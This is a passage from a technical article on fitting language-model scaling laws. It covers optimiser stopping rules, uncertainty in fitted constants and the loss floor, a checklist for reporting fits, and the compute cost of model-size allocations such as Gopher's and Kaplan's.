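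The documentation for SciPy's *minimize(method='L-BFGS-B')* shows that these rules do not adapt to a small objective. The search stops when a step's improvement, divided by the larger of the objective and 1, is at most 2.2 × 10^−9. For an objective below 1, the divisor is 1. If the objective is about 10^−5, the search stops at the first step that improves it by less than about 0.02%, although many such steps could add up to a large improvement.

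The search also stops when no slope exceeds 10^−5. For Chinchilla, the published and refitted values of log B differ by 1.6. If the slope along log B falls steadily from 10^−5 to zero over that distance, the objective falls by 0.5 × 1.6 × 10^−5, or 8 × 10^−6. Mlodozeniec and Frei report that the fits from the standard recipe were within 10^−5 of the lowest objective. The default stopping rules can therefore leave gaps as large as the ones they found, even if there are no separate local minima.

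This does not prove that early stopping caused the gaps. On the Llama 3 runs, for example, 32 starting points gave a better fit than 3,125. The smaller grid may have had a point near a better minimum, or both sets of searches may have stopped early at different distances from the same minimum. Repeating the baseline with the objective multiplied by a million would separate the two explanations, because any gap that remained would come from local minima.

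Li and colleagues tried different stopping thresholds and saw either the same solutions or unstable ones. However, the tightest threshold they list is 10^−8, which is looser than SciPy's default threshold for improvement per step. They also advise a dense grid of starting values because, in their experience, most optimisers move the constants only a short way from where they start. Many local minima would explain this, but so would searches that stop too soon.

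Each of the 14-fold to 146-fold ranges includes every fit as good as the one the recipe returned. If that fit was far from the best, the range includes many fits that a better search would rule out. As expected, denser grids usually narrowed the ranges. In the artificial example, fits within 1% of the lowest objective can still disagree widely, but nobody has yet calculated how much such fits disagree for the four real datasets.

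### Near-optimal ranges and bootstrap intervals

A near-optimal range comes from varying the constants while keeping the data fixed. A bootstrap, such as the one Besiroglu and colleagues applied to the recovered Chinchilla runs, instead resamples the data and finds the single best fit to each sample.

The near-optimal range doesn't account for randomness in the training runs. A different random seed would change the measured losses, which would change both the best fit and the set of fits close to it. Mlodozeniec and Frei acknowledge this and treat each measured loss as given. The bootstrap reflects some of that randomness, but its interval can be far too narrow if the refits stop early, as happened in the Chinchilla paper.

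The two can be compared if the margin for a near-optimal fit reflects the noise. If the formula is right and the runs' errors are independent, a standard likelihood approximation gives the margin that roughly corresponds to a 95% interval for one prediction. With Laplace-distributed errors, which suit a fit to absolute errors, the interval covers fits whose objective is within about 2% of the minimum for 123 runs, or 20% for ten runs. With normal errors, the
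margins are about 3% and 50%.

By this standard, the 1% margin in the artificial example is very strict, so the noise in ten runs allows even more disagreement than the 75-fold figure suggests. A margin of 180% is far too loose for any of the four real datasets, and a range based on it reflects the optimiser more than the evidence.

Neither method accounts for errors in the formula or faults shared by all the runs, such as a warmup that is too long for small models. A team can look for errors in the formula by fitting a second one, such as one with a free outer power, and comparing the two predictions at the target budget.

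### What to report about a fit

The checklist that Li and colleagues propose covers the formula, the training setup, the collection of losses and the fitting algorithm. It asks for the optimiser's settings and starting values and for any runs left out of the fit. It does not ask for the final value of the objective or for evidence that the search had finished, and a reader needs both to notice a fault like Chinchilla's. A useful report would include:

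1. The model size, token count, compute and final loss of every run, including excluded runs, with the rule for excluding them.
2. The method of counting parameters and compute, and the way batch size, warmup and learning rate change with scale.
3. The complete objective, including the Huber threshold, whether it uses logarithms and whether it sums or averages over runs.
4. The optimiser, its starting values and its stopping rules, preferably as working code.
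5. The constants to at least four decimals, their correlations and the objective they reach. Anyone who finds a lower objective on the same data then knows that the published fit was not the best.
6. The result of restarting the search with much tighter stopping rules and, where affordable, a proven lower bound on the objective.
7. The bootstrap interval and the near-optimal range at the target budget, for both the predicted loss and the best model size.
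8. A prediction for at least one larger run, fixed before training begins.

The first item matters most because other researchers who have the runs can redo the fit, test different objectives and calculate the ranges themselves, even if the original team did none of this.

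## What errors in the fits cost in compute and in forecasts

A wrong constant in a scaling law can lead a developer to train a model of the wrong size, or a forecaster to expect a loss that larger models will not reach. Slightly missing the best size wastes little compute, but following Kaplan's exponent wastes more as the compute budget grows. Forecasts are more sensitive to errors in the fit because they depend on the irreducible loss E, which the existing runs hardly determine.

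### How flat the optimum is

Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most 20% more compute to reach the same loss. The estimate comes from their formula for L(N, S). If r is the model's size divided by the most efficient size for that loss, the required compute rises by the factor

r × [1 + (α_S/α_N) × (1 − r^−α_N)]^(−1/α_S).

For a model 2.2 times too large, the calculation runs as follows:

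1. 2.2^−0.077 = 0.941, so the bracket is 1 + 9.87 × 0.059 = 1.58.
2. 1.58^(−1/0.76) = 0.547, so training takes 45% fewer steps.
3. Each step costs 2.2 times as much, and 2.2 × 0.547 = 1.20.

The same formula led to an allocation that later work rejected, so its estimate of flatness needs an independent check. The 2024 refit of the Chinchilla formula provides one. At the optimum, limited size accounts for a share a = 0.513 of the loss above E, and limited training accounts for the other b = 0.487. If the size changes by a factor r, the number of tokens has to change to keep the total the same, and the compute changes by

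r × [(1 − a × r^−α) / b]^(−1/β).

The two formulas give these multiples of the lowest possible compute:

| Size relative to the best | Kaplan formula | 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 20 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.39 | 1.26 |
| 0.6 | 1.16 | 1.12 |
| 2 | 1.16 | 1.15 |
| 2.2 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| 4 | 1.61 | 1.59 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 2.9 |

The formulas give very different best model sizes but nearly the same figure for the extra compute an oversized model needs to reach a target loss. In each, halving the best size adds more compute than doubling it. A model can't reach the target loss with any amount of text if it is smaller than 0.29 times the best size in the Kaplan formula, or 0.15 times in the refit.

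Kaplan and colleagues point out that training compute isn't the only consideration. A larger model finishes training in fewer steps, which helps a team with many chips and little time, while a smaller one takes less compute to run afterwards. Within a factor of two of the optimum, these considerations can easily outweigh the wasted compute. Even the 60% excess of tokens that Czech and colleagues inferred for Llama 3 would have wasted only 6.5% of the compute budget.

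### Gopher's split against Chinchilla's

Gopher was about four times larger than the best model for its budget, so it falls outside the flat region. The constants from Besiroglu and colleagues give these losses for the two models DeepMind trained:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Compute (6ND) | 5.04 × 10^23 | 5.88 × 10^23 |
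| Loss from limited size, 482.01/N^0.3478 | 0.0503 | 0.0815 |
| Loss from limited training, 2,085.43/D^0.3658 | 0.1321 | 0.0752 |
| Irreducible loss (E) | 1.8172 | 1.8172 |
| Total | 1.9996 | 1.9739 |

The gap is 0.026 nats, or 1.3% of the loss. About a sixth of it arises because Gopher had less compute by the 6ND formula, if we value that difference along optimal splits. To find what the poor split cost, we can ask how much compute an optimal run would need to match Gopher:

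1. With 5.76 × 10^23 FLOPs, the best split gives a loss of 0.1572 above E.
2. Under optimal splits, this part of the loss falls as C^−0.1783, where the exponent is αβ/(α+β).
3. Gopher's loss above E is 0.0503 + 0.1321 = 0.1824, which is 1.160 times as high.
4. Matching it therefore takes 1.160^(1/0.1783) = 2.3 times less compute than 5.76 × 10^23 FLOPs, or 2.5 × 10^23.
5. Gopher used 5.04 × 10^23, so its split needed 2.0 times the necessary budget.

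A model with 47 billion parameters trained on 890 billion tokens would have done as well as Gopher with half the compute. By the same calculation, training Chinchilla wasted less than 0.1% of its compute.

The factor of two is uncertain because small differences in loss correspond to large differences in compute. It rises to 3.1 with DeepMind's unrounded constants and drops to 1.4 with the constants fitted to all 245 recovered runs. Gopher comes out too large with all three sets of constants.

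A team looking only at the loss could easily miss such an error. Kaplan and colleagues saw losses vary by about 0.05 nats between runs of a 3-million-parameter model, and their experiments suggested that the variation was similar in larger models. This variation is twice the predicted difference in loss between Gopher and Chinchilla.

### A penalty that grows with compute

Kaplan's rule would have made Gopher larger still. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* calculates the cost of following it at any budget. The study treats the Chinchilla formula as exactly true, works out the loss of the model that Kaplan's rule recommends, and divides the budget by the compute an optimal split would need for that loss. The result is a multiplier:

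M(C) = 1.85 × 10^−20 × C × (28,738/C^0.2482 + 20.337/C^0.0756)^6.512.

The two terms in the bracket are the losses from limited size and limited training, and the power of 6.512 converts loss above E into compute.

Two choices make this multiplier high. The study uses the constants printed in the Chinchilla paper, including the β that rounding distorted. It also treats the whole budget as C_min, the compute a run would need with very small batches. At the critical batch size, only half of it counts, and Kaplan's rule then recommends a model about 40% smaller. Changing these choices one at a time gives the following multipliers:

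| Compute (FLOPs) | Published formula | With the 2024 refit | Refit, with half the budget as C_min |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | 3.7 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| 10^23 | 7.3 | 3.9 | 2.2 |
| 5.76 × 10^23 | 14 | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| 10^25 | 46 | 17 | 7.7 |
| 10^27 | 380 | 96 | 39 |

If the whole budget counts as C_min, Kaplan's rule and the refit give the same model size at about 9 × 10^18 FLOPs (a tenth of a petaflop-day), which is within the range OpenAI tested. Above that budget, Kaplan's size grows as C^0.73 and the best size as C^0.51, so the ratio between them grows as C^0.22. The error adds little to the loss at first, because loss changes slowly near the best size. At Gopher's budget, Kaplan's rule gives a model 7 to 11 times too large, depending on how much of the budget counts as C_min.

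According to the study, the gain from switching rules stays below tenfold across much of the compute range in current use. But by its formula, the gain passes tenfold at about 2.4 × 10^23 FLOPs, less than half of Gopher's budget. The study's shortcut for large budgets, M = 6.13 × 10^−12 × C^0.508, leaves out the loss from limited size. At 10^23 FLOPs the shortcut gives 3.0 and the full formula gives 7.3, so the full formula is safer.

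The lower rows of the table are long extrapolations. If the whole budget is counted as C_min, Kaplan's rule gives fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter above about 7 × 10^22 FLOPs. Besiroglu and colleagues left out the five runs with ratios that low because their losses were unexpectedly high. If those losses were typical, the real penalty would be larger than the refit implies.

### The share of progress due to the new rule

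The study used the multiplier to explain why language models needed so much less compute for a given performance in 2023 than in 2012. Its reference point is the LSTM, a type of recurrent network that was common before transformers. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, the study's figure for typical notable models of 2023, the improvements it examined add up to a 3,360-fold gain:

| Change | Gain in compute efficiency | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
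|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a transformer with Kaplan's allocation | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's allocation to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Other improvements | 2.6 | 12% |

Each share is a fraction of the total gain's logarithm, because the gains multiply. The new rule's 16% share depends on the choices used to estimate its gain. The refit reduces the rule's gain to 2.4 and its share to 11%, and counting half the budget as C_min reduces the share to 5%. The total stays the same because the study derived the transformer's gain of 352 by dividing a larger gain by the new rule's, so reducing the rule's gain raises the transformer's by the same factor.

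These figures describe a hypothetical developer who followed Kaplan's rule until 2022 and Chinchilla's afterwards. According to the study, the rule that many developers actually used is unknown. Gopher was already much smaller than Kaplan's rule recommends, and its split increased the compute needed by a factor of about 2.0, compared with 3.4 to 6.6 in the table. The calculation is better evidence of how much compute an uncorrected error would have wasted than of how much developers saved in practice.

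### Forecasts with and without a floor

Kaplan's compute law has no floor, so its predicted loss falls towards zero as compute grows, while the loss in the Chinchilla formula levels off at E. *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes*, a post from two months after the Chinchilla paper, converts Kaplan's law to FLOPs as L = 26.387/C^0.05. The next table compares it with three sets of Chinchilla constants: DeepMind's, the 2024 refit to 240 runs, and the fit to all 245 runs. Each assumes its own best split of compute between model size and training data.

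| Compute (FLOPs) | Kaplan, no floor | E = 1.69 | E = 1.82 | E = 1.89 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 2.35 | 2.30 | 2.31 | 2.31 |
| 10^24 | 1.66 | 1.90 | 1.96 | 2.00 |
| 10^27 | 1.18 | 1.76 | 1.86 | 1.92 |
| 10^30 | 0.83 | 1.72 | 1.83 | 1.90 |

Kaplan's team and DeepMind used different text and tokenizers, so the close agreement in the first row is partly luck, and only the shapes of the curves are strictly comparable. Kaplan's team expected its laws to fail at around 10^24 FLOPs, so it would not have endorsed the bottom rows of its column.

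The differences between the three Chinchilla fits are more troubling. The fits come from overlapping sets of runs, and their predicted losses at 10^21 FLOPs are within 0.02 nats of each other, but their predictions diverge at higher compute. Reaching a loss of 1.85 nats would take 6 × 10^24 FLOPs with DeepMind's constants and 4 × 10^27 with the refit. No amount of compute would be enough under the third fit, because it puts the irreducible loss, E, at 1.89 nats.

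The runs determine E, the loss floor, poorly because none of them reached a loss close to it. A higher floor with a steeper decline can fit the same losses as a lower floor with a slower decline. Videau and colleagues found E = 1.91 when they fitted the additive formula to the recovered Chinchilla runs and 1.85 when they added an outer power. On their own runs, the same change lowered E from 1.75 to 1.14. They conclude that the data determine the total loss but not how much of it is irreducible.

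E matters less for allocation because it is the same for every model, so it doesn't change which model size gives the lowest loss. But fits with a different E usually also have different exponents, which do affect the allocation. At Gopher's budget, the three fits give optimal sizes of 40, 72 and 123 billion parameters. If the middle one is right, using either of the others wastes about a tenth of the compute. The fits differ far more in the compute they predict is needed to reach a loss of 1.85 nats: two are more than 600-fold apart, and under the third no amount of compute is enough.

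This disagreement adds to the uncertainty that Mlodozeniec and Frei found within single datasets, where fits at least as good as the standard one differed 14-fold to 146-fold in the compute they predicted for a target loss. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) points out that uncertainty in the exponent widens a forecast in proportion to the logarithm of the extrapolation distance, and that estimating the loss floor, E, adds more uncertainty. The addition can be large. In the refit, the standard error of E is about 0.03 nats, while the predicted loss at 10^27 FLOPs is only 0.04 nats above E.

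A forecast should therefore state which value of E it uses and how the result changes with other values. Estimates from other datasets suggest a rough range to try, although the true E depends on the text and tokenizer. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* lists values from 1.68 to 2.01 for web text. It sets E at 1.9 for its own fits and reports that values from 1.6 to 2.2 give similar exponents. Its comparison of network designs is therefore fairly robust to the choice of E, but a forecast of the loss itself would still change with E.

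### Why a loss forecast is not a forecast of abilities

Czech and colleagues note that E dominates the loss at very large budgets, so all allocations eventually become about equally good. This is right if the difference is measured in nats. By the refit, a model 3.9 times too large has a loss 0.019 nats above the best at Gopher's budget and 0.005 nats above it at 10^27 FLOPs. But it wastes nearly half the compute in both cases. Whether 0.005 nats is worth that much compute depends on how a lower loss affects a model's abilities, which none of these formulas describes.

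Kaplan and colleagues explain why a small difference might matter near the lowest achievable loss. Suppose someone adds a string of random tokens to every text. No model can predict them, so every model's average loss rises, but no model has become less capable. The loss above E, the unpredictable part, is therefore a better measure than the total loss, and even a small reduction in the loss above E could bring a large improvement. Moving from Gopher's allocation to Chinchilla's reduces the total loss by 1.3%, but the loss above E by 14%.

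Some evidence for this view comes from outside language. A commenter on *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes* cites Henighan and colleagues, who found that generative models retrained as classifiers kept improving even as their loss approached the floor.

Average loss also may not show which abilities improve. Kaplan and colleagues compare it to economic growth, which can be smooth overall without showing which technologies are behind it. Chinchilla beat Gopher by 7.6 points on MMLU but scored the same on PIQA, so a single difference in loss can produce quite different gains across abilities. Forecasting a test score requires a second fit, from loss to score, and its errors add to those of the first.

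### Training past the optimum

Developers who expect heavy use often train small models on far more data than is compute-optimal. Huang and colleagues found in 2026 that models with 1 to 10 billion parameters were trained on a median of 1,040 tokens per parameter, about 50 times the Chinchilla ratio.

The refit can estimate what such a choice costs and when it pays off. Running a model takes about 2N FLOPs for each token it processes, since only the forward pass is needed. Compare a model of 8 billion parameters at the median ratio with the cheapest model to train that has the same predicted loss, 2.03 nats:

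| | Small model, long training | Compute-optimal model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 8 billion | 30 billion |
| Training tokens | 8.3 trillion | 580 billion |
| Training compute (FLOPs) | 4.0 × 10^23 | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| Compute per token in use (FLOPs) | 16 billion | 61 billion |

The small model takes almost four times as much compute to train as the large one and about a quarter as much to run. Training it takes an extra 2.9 × 10^23 FLOPs, but it saves 45 billion FLOPs on every token, so it uses less compute in total after about 6.5 trillion tokens of use. A developer who expects less use than that would do better with a model between these two sizes.

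The true break-even point may be later. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024), which extends the Chinchilla law to include the compute used to run a model, fitted the formula to increasingly large subsets of its training runs. Fits that used only ordinary ratios of tokens to parameters overestimated the benefit of very long training. If the fit used here does the same, the 8-billion-parameter model would have a somewhat higher loss than 2.03 nats, and the compute-optimal model that matches it would be smaller and need less compute than the one in the table. A team planning this kind of training needs to include some long runs of small models in its fit, even though those runs are far from the optimum it is trying to find.
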